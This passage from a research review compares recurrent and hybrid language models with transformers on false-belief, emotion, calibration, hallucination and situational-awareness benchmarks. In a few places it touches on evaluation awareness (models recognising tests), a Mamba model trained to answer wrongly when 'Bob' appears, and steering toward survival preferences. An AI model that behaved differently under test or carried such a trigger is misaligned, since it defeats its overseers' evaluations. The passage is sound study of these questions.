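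EntNet was also trained very differently from a language model. Nematzadeh and colleagues gave it thousands of false-belief questions with the right answers, then tested it on new stories from the same templates. Mamba and RWKV learn from general text, without anyone correcting their answers to such questions. EntNet is therefore evidence that a recurrent state can hold a belief separately from the facts if training rewards it for doing so. Only tests of language models can show whether training on ordinary text is enough to produce this ability.

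The idea of a separate memory for each character has remained in use longer than these networks. Steele and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Sclar and colleagues that improves a language model's answers by keeping an explicit graph of each character's beliefs while the model runs. Sclar and colleagues argued that theory of mind is inherently symbolic and that making models larger will not produce it. If they are right, plain transformers and plain recurrent models should both fall short.

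### RWKV and a test of emotional understanding

The only published result for a pure recurrent language model comes from the Situational Evaluation of Complex Emotional Understanding (SECEU), a test of 40 short scenarios that Wang, Li and colleagues presented in *Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2023). In one, a student thinks he did badly in a mathematics competition and then learns that he came in the top ten. For each scenario, the test-taker divides ten points among four emotions, in this case surprised, joyful, puzzled and proud.

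There is no correct answer in the usual sense. Wang and colleagues gave the test to 541 students and used their average answers as the standard. A model's score on an item is the straight-line distance between its four numbers and the students' four averages. In another scenario, about a model aeroplane that crashes but turns out to have a part that could be improved, the averages were 3.56 for expectant, 3.09 for excited, 1.78 for joyful and 1.57 for frustrated. An answer of 3, 3, 2 and 2 is 0.74 away from these, while putting all ten points on "frustrated" is 9.8 away. Wang and colleagues average the distances over all 40 items to get $d$, and convert it to a scale on which the average student scores 100:

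$$\text{EQ} = 100 + 15 \times \frac{2.79 - d}{0.822}.$$

The values 2.79 and 0.822 are the mean and standard deviation of the students' own distances.

RWKV-v4, with 13 billion parameters, gave no meaningful answer to 31 of the 40 items. Wang and colleagues marked it as failed and gave it no EQ score. Their table lists its size, release date and type of fine-tuning, but not its training text. They call architecture an influential factor, and contrast RWKV, which failed, with transformers such as the GPT series, which "generally performed well".

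Their own results do not support that contrast. Several transformers failed in the same way or worse.

| Model | Architecture | Items without a meaningful answer | EQ with special prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV-v4, 13B | recurrent | 31 of 40 | failed |
| Fastchat, 3B | transformer | 31 of 40 | failed |
| LLaMA, 13B | transformer | 40 of 40 | failed |
| DaVinci, 175B | transformer | 40 of 40 | 87 |
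| Curie, 13B | transformer | 40 of 40 | 102 |
| Babbage, 3B | transformer | 40 of 40 | 100 |

The OpenAI models DaVinci, Curie and Babbage at first did worse than RWKV because they gave no answers. They completed the test after Wang and colleagues added prompts such as two worked examples with written reasoning. Wang and colleagues say that RWKV, LLaMA and Fastchat failed even with prompts, but their methods section describes the four prompting techniques only for OpenAI models, so it is unclear whether RWKV got the same prompts.

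Fine-tuning took LLaMA 13B from complete failure to slightly above the average student without changing its architecture. The fine-tuned versions, Alpaca and Vicuna, scored 104 and 105. The RWKV and Fastchat models also had some fine-tuning, but it did not help them as much.

RWKV-v4 probably could not produce four numbers adding up to ten when instructed to, which is weak evidence about whether it could work out how the student felt. Even a clear failure to work that out would be weak evidence about later versions of RWKV, which update their state differently. Wang and colleagues call their findings "biased and inconclusive" because they tested so few models.

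SECEU also differs from the false-belief task, since a reader can often tell how someone feels from the events alone, without tracking who knows what. Wang and colleagues chose not to use theory-of-mind tasks because they considered them too varied to form one standard test and so easy that they would not distinguish one healthy adult from another.

### A hybrid among 22 models

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) used a much broader test on 22 models, including the hybrid Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, though the paper apparently doesn't treat it as a hybrid. The benchmark has 8,513 multiple-choice items of 46 kinds, in Chinese and English. Besides false beliefs, the items cover lies, hidden emotions, conflicting desires and what a person can see from another position.

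Tong and colleagues compare models by release date, size and whether the weights are public. Early models such as Llama 2 scored between 45% and 55%, and the best models of late 2025 scored above 80%. They do not discuss Qwen3-Next separately when describing these overall results, but an appendix charts every model's results on each task.

Qwen3-Next's score could not show the effect of its hybrid design in any case, because none of the other 21 models is a close match. The nearest relative, Qwen3-235B, is a transformer with about three times as many parameters, and it uses 22 billion per token compared with Qwen3-Next's 3 billion. A lower score for Qwen3-Next could be due to its smaller size, and an equal score could mean that better training data had made up for that.

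The answer format is less of a concern. The models had to reply with a letter. In the comparison on academic questions, Mamba models had trouble with this format, but the hybrid handled it well. Tong and colleagues also asked each question five times with the options in different positions, so a model could not gain by preferring one letter.

They found that older kinds of theory-of-mind question no longer distinguish between strong models, since average accuracy on most of them was between 90% and 100%. A hybrid that did well on these questions would only match nearly every other recent model. Questions about what another person can see were far harder, with a median accuracy of about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. These questions might reveal more about architecture, but a test that almost all models fail doesn't distinguish between them either.

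### The large false-belief studies tested only transformers

Trott and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of the false-belief task in open models. They tested 41 models on the 192 passages about characters like Sean and compared the log-odds of the two places. The models come from five families (Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5), all of them transformers.

In 14 of the 41 models (34%), the log-odds changed significantly with what the character knew, always in the right direction. Versions of OLMo 2 13B had the best accuracy, 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. The average over all 41 models was 56.4%, a little above chance.

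In an appendix, Trott and colleagues report results for seven larger models, again all transformers. They are versions of Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Mixtral 8x7B. All seven were sensitive to the character's knowledge, but their accuracy ranged from 57.8%, for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, to 73.4%.

Trott and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities a model assigns could fully account for human answers. For every model, adding information about whether the character had seen the move to these probabilities improved predictions of people's answers. They concluded that the language statistics these models learned explain some, but not all, of people's sensitivity to beliefs.

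Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 models from OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, K2-V2 and Llama 3.1 and 3.2 on the same 192 passages. None of these models is recurrent or hybrid either. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) follows OLMo 2 and Pythia models, all transformers, through training. The studies of 41 and 17 models and the seven models from the appendix add up to 65 entries, some of them repeated, and none is recurrent.

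Trott and colleagues say it is unclear whether their sample represents everything that learns from the statistics of text. They mention architecture as one way models could differ, and they confine their claims to the models they tested.

Their results still help interpret future results. Most transformers in the main sample, 27 of 41, showed no significant sensitivity, so a single recurrent model that also showed none would be unremarkable. If recurrent models had the same 27-in-41 chance of failing, three in a row would fail 29% of the time, and it would take eight to bring the probability below 5%. This calculation assumes that the models are independent and similar in size to the transformers. But Trott and colleagues found that models from the same family gave similar patterns of answers, so eight sizes of Mamba trained on the same text would be much weaker evidence than eight separate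 models.

Models suitable for a small theory-of-mind comparison have existed since 2023. Gu and Dao compared Mamba with Pythia transformers and RWKV models, all trained on the same data with the same tokenizer for 300 billion tokens. RWKV trained on passages of 1,024 tokens and the other two on passages of 2,048, but false-belief passages are far shorter than either. *Revenge of the Fallen?* (2024) used the three families to predict measures of how people process language as they read, and found that the recurrent models matched the transformers. That result concerns general similarity to human readers and does not involve anyone's beliefs.

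A false-belief test on these models might be uninformative, though, because Pythia, the transformer they would be compared with, is weak. In *Developmental Trajectories*, Pythia 12B was about as accurate as OLMo 2 13B on the true-belief passages but less accurate on the false-belief ones. Gu and Dao's largest Mamba has only 2.8 billion parameters. If that model and the Pythia model of the same size both failed, the comparison would show only that neither was good enough for the test.

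Scores on Social IQa, a multiple-choice benchmark about everyday social situations, would not show whether a hybrid is better at theory of mind than a matched transformer. The benchmark asks questions such as why someone did something or how another person would feel afterwards. A model can often answer these from general knowledge of how people behave, and few of them depend on a character having a false belief. A hybrid that scored higher might just have more common-sense knowledge.

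### Does passing the test show theory of mind?

Researchers disagree about what passing these tests means, even for transformers. According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, Kosinski tested GPT-4 on 40 new false-belief tasks written by an assistant who did not know his hypothesis, and it solved about as many as six-year-old children do. He argued that theory of mind had emerged from language modelling. Ullman replied with altered stories, including one about a transparent bag of popcorn, and Shapira and colleagues published further tests in 2024. Kouwenhoven and colleagues summarise this work as showing that small changes in wording made models fail questions they had previously answered correctly. Critics object that the models had learned the usual pattern of a false-belief story and its usual answer.

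Steele and colleagues say that Ullman's changes left the answer the same for a human reader, but in the transparent-bag story the answer does change, because the character can now see the popcorn. A model that still gives the old answer there may be repeating a pattern, whereas a model that fails after a change that should make no difference is fragile.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that wording differences among the 192 passages affected accuracy. The correct answer is the same whether the last sentence says where Sean "thinks" the book is or where he "goes to get" it. The OLMo 2 models had these accuracies at the end of their main training stage.

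| Passage and last sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | 25.0% | 4.2% | 54.2% | 83.3% |
| False belief, "thinks" | 29.2% | 56.2% | 93.8% | 97.9% |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 77.1% | 100% | 89.6% | 75.0% |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75.0% | 68.8% | 18.8% | 35.4% |

The 32B model answered nearly all false-belief passages with "thinks" correctly, but it got almost two-thirds of the true-belief passages with the same last sentence wrong. It seems to treat "thinks" as a sign that the character is mistaken, so a test with only the false-belief passages would make its theory of mind look nearly perfect.

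Ordinary usage may explain this. People tend to say "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" when they are unsure whether Bo went or know that he didn't, and "Alex knows" when they are sure that he did. A model that learns from text can learn to associate "thinks" with false beliefs. To check that the word was responsible, Kouwenhoven and colleagues took pairs of passages that differed only in the last sentence and computed the average difference in the activations of OLMo 2 7B Instruct. Adding this difference to the model's middle layers made it more accurate on false-belief passages with "goes to get", and subtracting it made it less accurate. The effects were reversed for true-belief passages with "goes to get".

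In reply to the objection, Trott and colleagues point out that "thinks" influences people in the same direction, and that the human effect is close to the middle of the range for the 41 models. If this bias ruled out theory of mind, it would rule it out in people too. Kouwenhoven and colleagues say that their results do not prove that models lack genuine reasoning about beliefs, because a learned association with "thinks" could interfere with such reasoning. The order of the places was balanced, so a simple preference for the last place named cannot explain the sensitivity in 14 models. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also established that the passages were not in the OLMo models' training data, so those models could not have memorized them.

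These replies make the positive results harder to dismiss, but they don't establish that the models reason about beliefs. What the character had seen affected people's answers far more than any model's, while the word "thinks" affected models and people about equally. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement to uncertainty about whether models should be expected to match human behaviour. If only behaviour matters, the sensitivity of the 14 models can count as a limited success, but finding out how they produce their answers requires looking inside them as well as measuring accuracy.

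The word "thinks" comes only a few tokens before the gap, so a recurrent model can use it as a cue without remembering that Sean left the room. A layer that favours recent information might depend on the word more than a transformer does, though nobody has tested this. High accuracy on false-belief passages with "thinks" would therefore be weak evidence that a recurrent state had kept Sean's belief. High accuracy on both kinds of passage with "goes to get" would be much better evidence, because the last sentence no longer contains a cue to the answer.

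OLMo 2 7B is a transformer, but with the wording "goes to get", it scores 100% on true-belief passages and 4.2% on false-belief ones. This is almost exactly the pattern expected from a recurrent model that overwrites the book's old location. The same scores from a Mamba model would therefore not be enough by themselves to attribute the failures to its recurrent state.

A recurrent model can also fail an altered story because it lost the detail that changed. If it answers that the person with the transparent bag believes it contains chocolate, it may have lost the word "transparent" before it reached the question, or it may have kept the word but failed to use what it implies. Control questions like those from 2018 can separate these cases. If the model correctly answers that the bag is transparent and contains popcorn, its mistake is about the person's belief.

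## How have they done on tests of self-knowledge and situational awareness?

The closest thing to a self-knowledge result for a hybrid comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models. In June 2026, it gave Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra 71% on a measure of how often a model avoids answering wrongly when it doesn't have the right answer. Searches found no calibration measurements or situational-awareness results for Mamba, RWKV, xLSTM or any hybrid. Some studies compare how often recurrent models and transformers state falsehoods, which is a related but different question.

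### Calibration error

Testers usually summarise calibration in one number, the expected calibration error. They sort a model's answers into $M$ bins by confidence, and in each bin they compare the model's average confidence with the share of answers it got right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|.$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used ten bins, each with the same number of answers. Several methods in this field come from that study, which tested Anthropic's transformers with 800 million to 52 billion parameters.

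Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 with 90% confidence and 50 with 50% confidence. It gets 40 of the first group right and 30 of the second. If each group is a bin, the model is 10 points overconfident in the first and 10 points underconfident in the second, so its calibration error is 0.10. Without bins, the two errors would cancel out, because its average confidence and overall accuracy are both 70%.

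Now suppose another model also gets 70 answers right but gives every answer a confidence of 70%. Its calibration error is zero, yet its confidence is no help in finding the 30 wrong answers. For this reason *CALIBER* (2026) reports calibration error together with a measure called AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model that always gives 70% scores 0.50, the same as guessing, and the model that varies its confidence scores 0.62. The model with the worse calibration error is therefore better at telling what it knows. (The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, combines both qualities, and here it is 0.21 for both models.)

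Lettered multiple-choice questions, the format in which transformers are best calibrated, could give a misleading picture of Mamba's self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest models were well calibrated when the prompt listed the options with letters and the model chose a letter. Without a list, a model may divide its probability between two forms of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". But with lettered options, the Mamba models of Waleffe and colleagues did little better than guessing. If such a model spread its probability almost evenly over four letters, its confidence and accuracy would both be a little above 25%, and its calibration error would be close to zero, even on questions where the cloze format showed that it knew much more.

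A fair comparison would also have to hold size and later training constant. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) reports that larger models were usually both more accurate and better calibrated. It describes its methods as working across architectures, but the models it names (T5, BART and GPT-2) are all transformers. Kadavath and colleagues found the same trend with size, and also found that training on human feedback made a model look badly calibrated. Adjusting the model's temperature, a single number that makes all its probabilities more or less extreme, mostly fixed this. A raw calibration gap between an instruction-tuned hybrid and a transformer could therefore come from how their developers tuned them.

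### Asking a model whether it knows

Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether models could judge their own answers. After a model answered an open question, they showed it the question and its answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and measured the probability it assigned to "true", which they called P(True). They tried this on trivia, story completion, arithmetic, mathematical word problems and programming. The 52-billion-parameter model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were more accurate than its answers overall. The model judged better still when it saw several of its own attempts before rating one of them.

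A second measure, P(IK), for "I know", is the predicted probability that the model will answer a question correctly. The researchers added a small classifier to the model and trained it to make this prediction from the question alone. If a model answers the same question ten times and is right four times, the true value is 0.4. After training on trivia, the classifier could partly distinguish the mathematics and programming questions that the model could answer from those it couldn't, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated there. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a relevant document.

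The classifier might predict well only because it had learned which questions are hard for everyone. For example, an obscure footballer's birthplace is probably a harder question than the capital of France, and a classifier could learn this without information about a particular model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two about equally capable models trained on different text. Each predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, although training on one model's record instead of the other's made only a small difference. No one seems to have made this comparison between a transformer and a recurrent model.

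A more recent method simply asks for a yes or a no. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, put a trivia question to a model and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answer. They scored the result as

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate}).$$

The hit rate is how often the model outputs yes for questions it answers correctly, and the false alarm rate is how often it outputs yes for those it gets wrong. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each rate to a position on the normal curve. A score of 0 means the yes or no carries no information, 1 is moderate, and 2.5 is close to perfect.

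Gemini 3 Flash's results show why simple agreement is not enough to measure self-knowledge. Its yes or no matched its performance on 90.7% of the questions, the highest of the three proprietary models. But it got 92.7% of the questions right and said yes 96.3% of the time, so the two would usually have matched even if they were unrelated. Park and colleagues' figures imply that it said yes to 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong, and its $d'$ was only 0.68.

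All the open models in the study (from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families) are transformers. Before any special training, they scored between 0.04 and 0.64. Park and colleagues made small random changes to each model's weights and favoured the versions that answered correctly more often and assessed their own knowledge more accurately. This raised Qwen 2.5 3B's score from 0.29 to 1.02 without changing its architecture. So if a hybrid scored 0.7 points higher than an ordinary transformer, its training could explain the gap as well as its architecture could.

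### Declining to answer

A model can also show what it knows by declining to answer questions it would get wrong. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The model has no search tools and is told in the prompt that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

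If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of replies of each kind, in that order, the two main scores are

$$\text{index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}.$$

The index subtracts a point for each wrong answer and gives zero points for a refusal. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not answer correctly.

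These scores may not reflect self-knowledge. For example, a model might get 30 of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all.

| What the model does | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 30 | 70 | 0 | 100% | −40 |
| Refuses 63 questions at random | 11 | 26 | 63 | 29% | −15 |
| Refuses 50 of the 70 it would get wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 | 29% | +10 |

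Random refusals lower the hallucination rate as much as well-chosen ones. The index distinguishes the two, but it also depends on how many facts the model knows. A model that refused every question would score 0 on the index, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models Jackson and colleagues tested.

Nemotron 3 Ultra's 71% is a score for avoiding hallucination, so its hallucination rate should be 29%, the same as in the last two rows. The model is certainly a hybrid. DeepLearning.AI's article *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* describes it as a larger version of Nemotron 3 Super that interleaves Mamba and attention layers, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also calls the smaller model a hybrid.

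Nemotron 3 Ultra's score of 71% is good by the standards of the original results. In 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and GPT-5 at its high setting had one of 81%, although GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and Haiku only 16%. So Nemotron 3 Ultra often declines to answer when it doesn't have the right answer. The score alone doesn't establish whether it refuses the right questions or just refuses a lot, and there is no transformer trained in the same way to compare it with. Nvidia refined the model with supervised examples and reinforcement learning, either of which could have taught it to refuse more often.

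Another Nvidia model, Nemotron Nano 9B V2, had a better index in 2025 than other models of its size and some larger ones. Jackson and colleagues do not give its architecture, though Nvidia's later Nemotron 3 Nano is a hybrid. They suggest that changes to architecture or training might improve reliability without making models bigger. They also cite Llama Nemotron Super 49B v1.5, which Nvidia derived from a Llama transformer, as doing unusually well for its size. Because both models come from Nvidia and one is a transformer, Nvidia's training could explain their results at least as well as recurrent layers could.

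### Hallucination tests on Mamba, RWKV and hybrids

The broadest comparison of architectures is *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (2024), in which Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues ran 20 hallucination tasks on transformers, Mamba and RWKV-6 models, Falcon Mamba, and hybrids such as Jamba and RecurrentGemma. Overall, neither the transformers nor the other models hallucinated more. There were differences on some tasks, but comparing two closely matched models often showed the opposite difference.

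One task, TruthfulQA, asks about common myths and misconceptions. In the version below, the score is the share of probability a model gives to the true answers on a list. PopQA asks about little-known facts. MemoTrap asks for a well-known proverb with an unusual ending, to see whether the model follows the instruction or recites the proverb. TriviaQA asks ordinary trivia questions.

| Model | Architecture | TruthfulQA | PopQA | MemoTrap | TriviaQA |
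|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba 7B | recurrent | 53.4 | 0.7 | 58.8 | 64.1 |
| Falcon 7B | transformer | 34.3 | 17.5 | 38.9 | 58.7 |
| Mamba 2.8B | recurrent | 35.7 | 11.9 | 47.3 | 36.7 |
| Pythia 2.8B | transformer | 36.3 | 6.0 | 51.0 | 27.4 |

Huang and colleagues concluded that recurrent models and hybrids miss rare facts but follow the prompt more closely. The Falcon models fit this description, but Mamba and Pythia, which were trained on the same text, do not. Mamba did better than Pythia on rare facts and worse on the altered proverbs. It also lacked the 19-point advantage on TruthfulQA that the Mamba model in the Falcon pair had.

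To explain the exception, the researchers suggest that 300 billion training tokens may be too few for the pattern to appear, since most of the other models had more than a trillion. This is possible, but the two Falcon models also learned from different text, which could explain their results even if architecture had no effect.

Falcon Mamba's PopQA score is also suspiciously low. A model that answers 64% of TriviaQA questions correctly should be able to answer more than 0.7% of PopQA's, even if they are obscure. Jamba shows a similar gap, with 58.3% on TriviaQA and 0.4% on PopQA. Huang and colleagues counted an answer only if it matched the expected wording exactly, and their TriviaQA prompts included eight worked examples showing the form an answer should take. The two models may have had more correct answers on PopQA than their scores suggest, but phrased them differently.

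TruthfulQA would be a poor measure of self-knowledge even in a perfect comparison. Pythia's scores in the study fell from 46.5 for the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, to 32.0 for the largest, with 12 billion. The small model probably scored higher because it had learned fewer of the popular myths and divided its probability more evenly, not because it was better at judging its own knowledge. RWKV-6 models show the opposite trend, rising from 36.7 at 1.6 billion parameters to 45.4 at 14 billion. A model can also score well by learning the truth about each myth, even if it has no information about where its knowledge ends.

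The same problem affects the result from Waleffe and colleagues, which is the best-controlled evidence on TruthfulQA for any hybrid. Their hybrid outscored its matched transformer on all 12 of their standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. Those tasks included tests of common sense and school science as well as TruthfulQA, so the hybrid's lead on TruthfulQA may only mean that it was a better model overall.

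SQuADv2 comes closer to testing whether a model can recognise what it doesn't know. It gives the model a passage and a question, and sometimes the passage does not contain the answer. Mamba 2.8B scored 13.8 and Pythia 2.8B scored 20.0. A recurrent model could lose points by answering questions it should have refused, or because its state no longer held the sentence it needed, and the combined score does not separate the two.

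Huang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which they replaced half of the attention layers in Llama 3 8B, a transformer, with Mamba layers and trained the new layers. For comparison, they reset the same share of attention layers to their untrained state and retrained them. The Mamba version scored 39.1 on factual accuracy and the attention version 39.0, both well below the original model's 48.1.

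The gap was larger on hallucination detection, in which a model mostly judges whether a statement or reply is false. The version with Mamba layers scored 53.3 and the version with reset attention layers scored 44.3. After instruction tuning on the same data, the gap almost disappeared, with scores of 53.6 and 52.8. This task resembles P(True), except that someone else wrote the statements, so a model can do well by knowing the facts without being able to spot its own mistakes.

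### Does a hybrid recognise a test?

The Situational Awareness Dataset, a 2024 benchmark, tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances. Its tasks include recognising text the model wrote, predicting its own behaviour, and telling whether a prompt comes from a test or a real user. The original results cover GPT, Claude and Llama 2 models, none of them known to be recurrent or hybrid. Searches found no later scores for recurrent or hybrid models.

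Searches also found no measurements of evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, for the open hybrids Qwen 3.5, Nemotron 3 and Kimi Linear, although outside researchers could test for it. The exact model matters when interpreting results for these families. For example, "Nemotron" covers both the hybrid Nemotron 3 models and Llama Nemotron Super, so the family name alone does not identify the architecture tested.

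There is little reason to expect architecture to matter when a short prompt contains the clue that the model is being tested. But in a long task, the only clue might be an odd file name that the model read thousands of tokens earlier. If a pure recurrent model had forgotten the name, it would fail because of its limited memory, but the failure would be counted as a lack of situational awareness.

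### Answers to "What are you?"

A tester can also ask a model what it is, but developers often include the answer in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. If the training conversations contain a question about the assistant's identity and a reply with its name and maker, the model learns that reply as it learns any other.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires a self-description to be grounded as well as accurate. A grounded description depends on what it describes, so it would change if that were different. His example of an accurate description that isn't grounded is a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because its developer trained it to say so, not because it examined its own architecture.

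The altered Llama models show how hard this condition is to meet. Mamba layers replaced half of their attention layers, but the rest of the model stayed the same at first, including whatever it had learned about its identity. If such a model still called itself a pure transformer, its answer would clearly not depend on its architecture. A correct answer from a recurrent model is little better as evidence of self-knowledge if its developer wrote "I am based on Mamba" into the training conversations.

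A model's wrong answers about itself can also show where its self-description came from. Developers often train assistants on conversations written by other companies' models, and these assistants may then give another model's name. For example, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, fine-tuned Mamba and RWKV models on OpenHermes 2.5, a set of synthetic conversations, but did not ask the models who they were. Searches found no documented case of a recurrent model identifying itself as another company's model. Such a case would show that the model had copied its self-description from text, which transformers can also do.

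### Steering, misreporting and introspection

Paulo and colleagues tested whether tools for studying transformers also work on recurrent models. By adding certain patterns to the activations of Mamba and RWKV, they made answers with a given trait, such as a preference for survival, more or less likely, by up to 15 percentage points in Mamba. They also trained Mamba to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and simple classifiers could still read the right answer from its activations. Neither experiment tests self-knowledge, because the researchers altered the models' activations in the first and read them with their own classifiers in the second.

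Lindsey tested introspection by inserting a concept into a model's activations and asking the model whether it noticed anything unusual. He tested only Claude models, which he treats as transformers.

The table lists what is available for recurrent and hybrid models, including the hallucination tests that do not measure self-knowledge directly.

| Test | Recurrent or hybrid models covered | Result |
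|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | none found | none found |
| P(True), P(IK) or stated confidence | none found | none found |
| Yes-or-no reports of knowing ($d'$) | none found | none found |
| Refusing instead of answering wrongly (AA-Omniscience) | Nemotron 3 Ultra (hybrid) | 71% for avoiding hallucination; no matched transformer |
| The same benchmark, overall index | Nemotron Nano 9B V2 (architecture not given in the study) | better than other models of its size |
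| TruthfulQA | Mamba 2.8B | 35.7, against 36.3 for Pythia 2.8B |
| TruthfulQA | 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 hybrid | ahead of the transformer trained on the same data |
| Recognising unanswerable questions (SQuADv2, combined score) | Mamba 2.8B | 13.8, against 20.0 for Pythia 2.8B |
| Situational Awareness Dataset | none found | none found |
| Evaluation awareness | none found | none found |
| Naming itself or its architecture | none found | none found |
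| Noticing planted concepts | none found | none found |

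## How much do these models share with transformers besides the architecture?

Recurrent models and transformers are trained on the same task, often with the same text, and some recurrent models begin as transformers. Two models with different architectures may therefore give similar answers because of their shared training or origin. Small models that differ only in architecture make very similar predictions.

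### Training three architectures on identical text

For *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared architectures by training 18 small models, called the Parc models (for "parallel architecture"). Six are transformers with Pythia's design and 160 million parameters, six are Mamba models with 130 million, and six are RWKV-4 models with 169 million. All 18 use the same tokenizer and were trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The six models of each architecture have different random seeds, which set their starting weights and the order of the training text. The three models that share a seed, one of each architecture, were trained on the same passages in the same order.

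Training took 4,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or 2 billion tokens. The researchers took sentences from another web collection, excluded any that appeared in the training data, and picked one word in each. They recorded the log probability that each of the 18 models gave to that word. By step 80, the models had read about 42 million tokens, 2% of the total. At every checkpoint from then on, the correlation between any two models was at least 0.93, whether they differed in architecture or only in seed.

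Simple properties of the words explain much of this similarity. Michaelov and colleagues tried to predict the log probabilities from how common a word is, how often it follows the previous four words, and how close its meaning is to that of the words before it. They also included other transformers, with up to 12 billion parameters. Early in training, when the models relied most on word frequency, the three properties explained between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The share fell as training went on, but after the first steps it stayed above half.

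All the models also learned in the same order, matching the frequencies of single words first and those of longer and longer sequences later. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that learning to predict the next word may be the largest influence on this order, and perhaps the decisive one.

A correlation of 0.93 still leaves room for two models to disagree about where Sean thinks his book is. It means that one model's log probabilities account for about 86% of the variance in the other's. Suppose that log probabilities vary from word to word with a standard deviation of 3. The part that the other model doesn't account for then has a standard deviation of

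$$3 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.93^2} \approx 1.1,$$

which is the logarithm of 3. A typical disagreement would be large enough to triple the probability of "box". A correlation over all kinds of words also depends heavily on easy cases, such as both models finding "the" more likely than "sweater" in most sentences. The models could agree on all of these and still respond differently when Sean leaves the room.

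The Parc models are also too small to provide much evidence about belief reasoning. Transformers with 3 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as the Parc models, failed the belief test with the painted cup. In the Pythia family, the three word properties explained the least variance in the largest models late in training, when those models also began to outperform smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Any ability to reason about beliefs would probably show up in the variance that word frequency and short phrases don't explain. The Parc experiment provides little evidence about whether architectures agree in that remaining variance.

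### Comparing the models with human readers

*Revenge of the Fallen?* tested whether larger models of the three architectures give low probability to the same words that people find surprising. It covered 14 Pythia, RWKV and Mamba models with 129 million to 3 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text. For each word in 12 sets of human data, the researchers computed each model's surprisal, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the word, and measured how well it predicted people's responses.

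Six of the datasets record the N400, a brain signal that researchers often use to measure how strongly a reader had predicted a word. On all six, a Mamba or RWKV model fitted best. Mamba fitted better than Pythia at most sizes, and on one dataset at every size. But only 14 models could be compared on each dataset, and none of these differences between architectures remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

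The other six datasets record reading times. Two of them come from eye tracking and measure how long a reader takes from first looking at a word to first moving on to the next one. On these two, Pythia did at least as well as the recurrent models at every size, and Mamba's disadvantage remained significant after correction on both. When the researchers compared models equally good at predicting text, instead of models of equal size, Mamba and RWKV were both significantly worse on one of the two. The study does not establish which feature of the architectures causes this.

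These differences were mostly much smaller than the differences between large and small models of the same architecture, so a model's size was a better guide than its architecture to how closely its predictions matched human readers. In all three families, larger models usually predicted the brain signal better and the reading times worse.

### Do recurrent models make the same mistakes as transformers?

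Two models can have the same accuracy and fail on different questions. To measure how alike their answers are, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced CAPA, short for "chance adjusted probabilistic agreement". It compares the agreement between two models with the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

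Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected by chance. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than two unrelated models of the same accuracy would.

Suppose two models each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly, and each question has four options. If their mistakes were unrelated, both models would be right on 49 questions and both would be wrong on 9. On a third of those 9, they would happen to choose the same wrong option. The expected agreement is therefore 52 questions. If the models actually choose the same option on 64 questions, CAPA is

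$$\frac{0.64 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} = 0.25.$$

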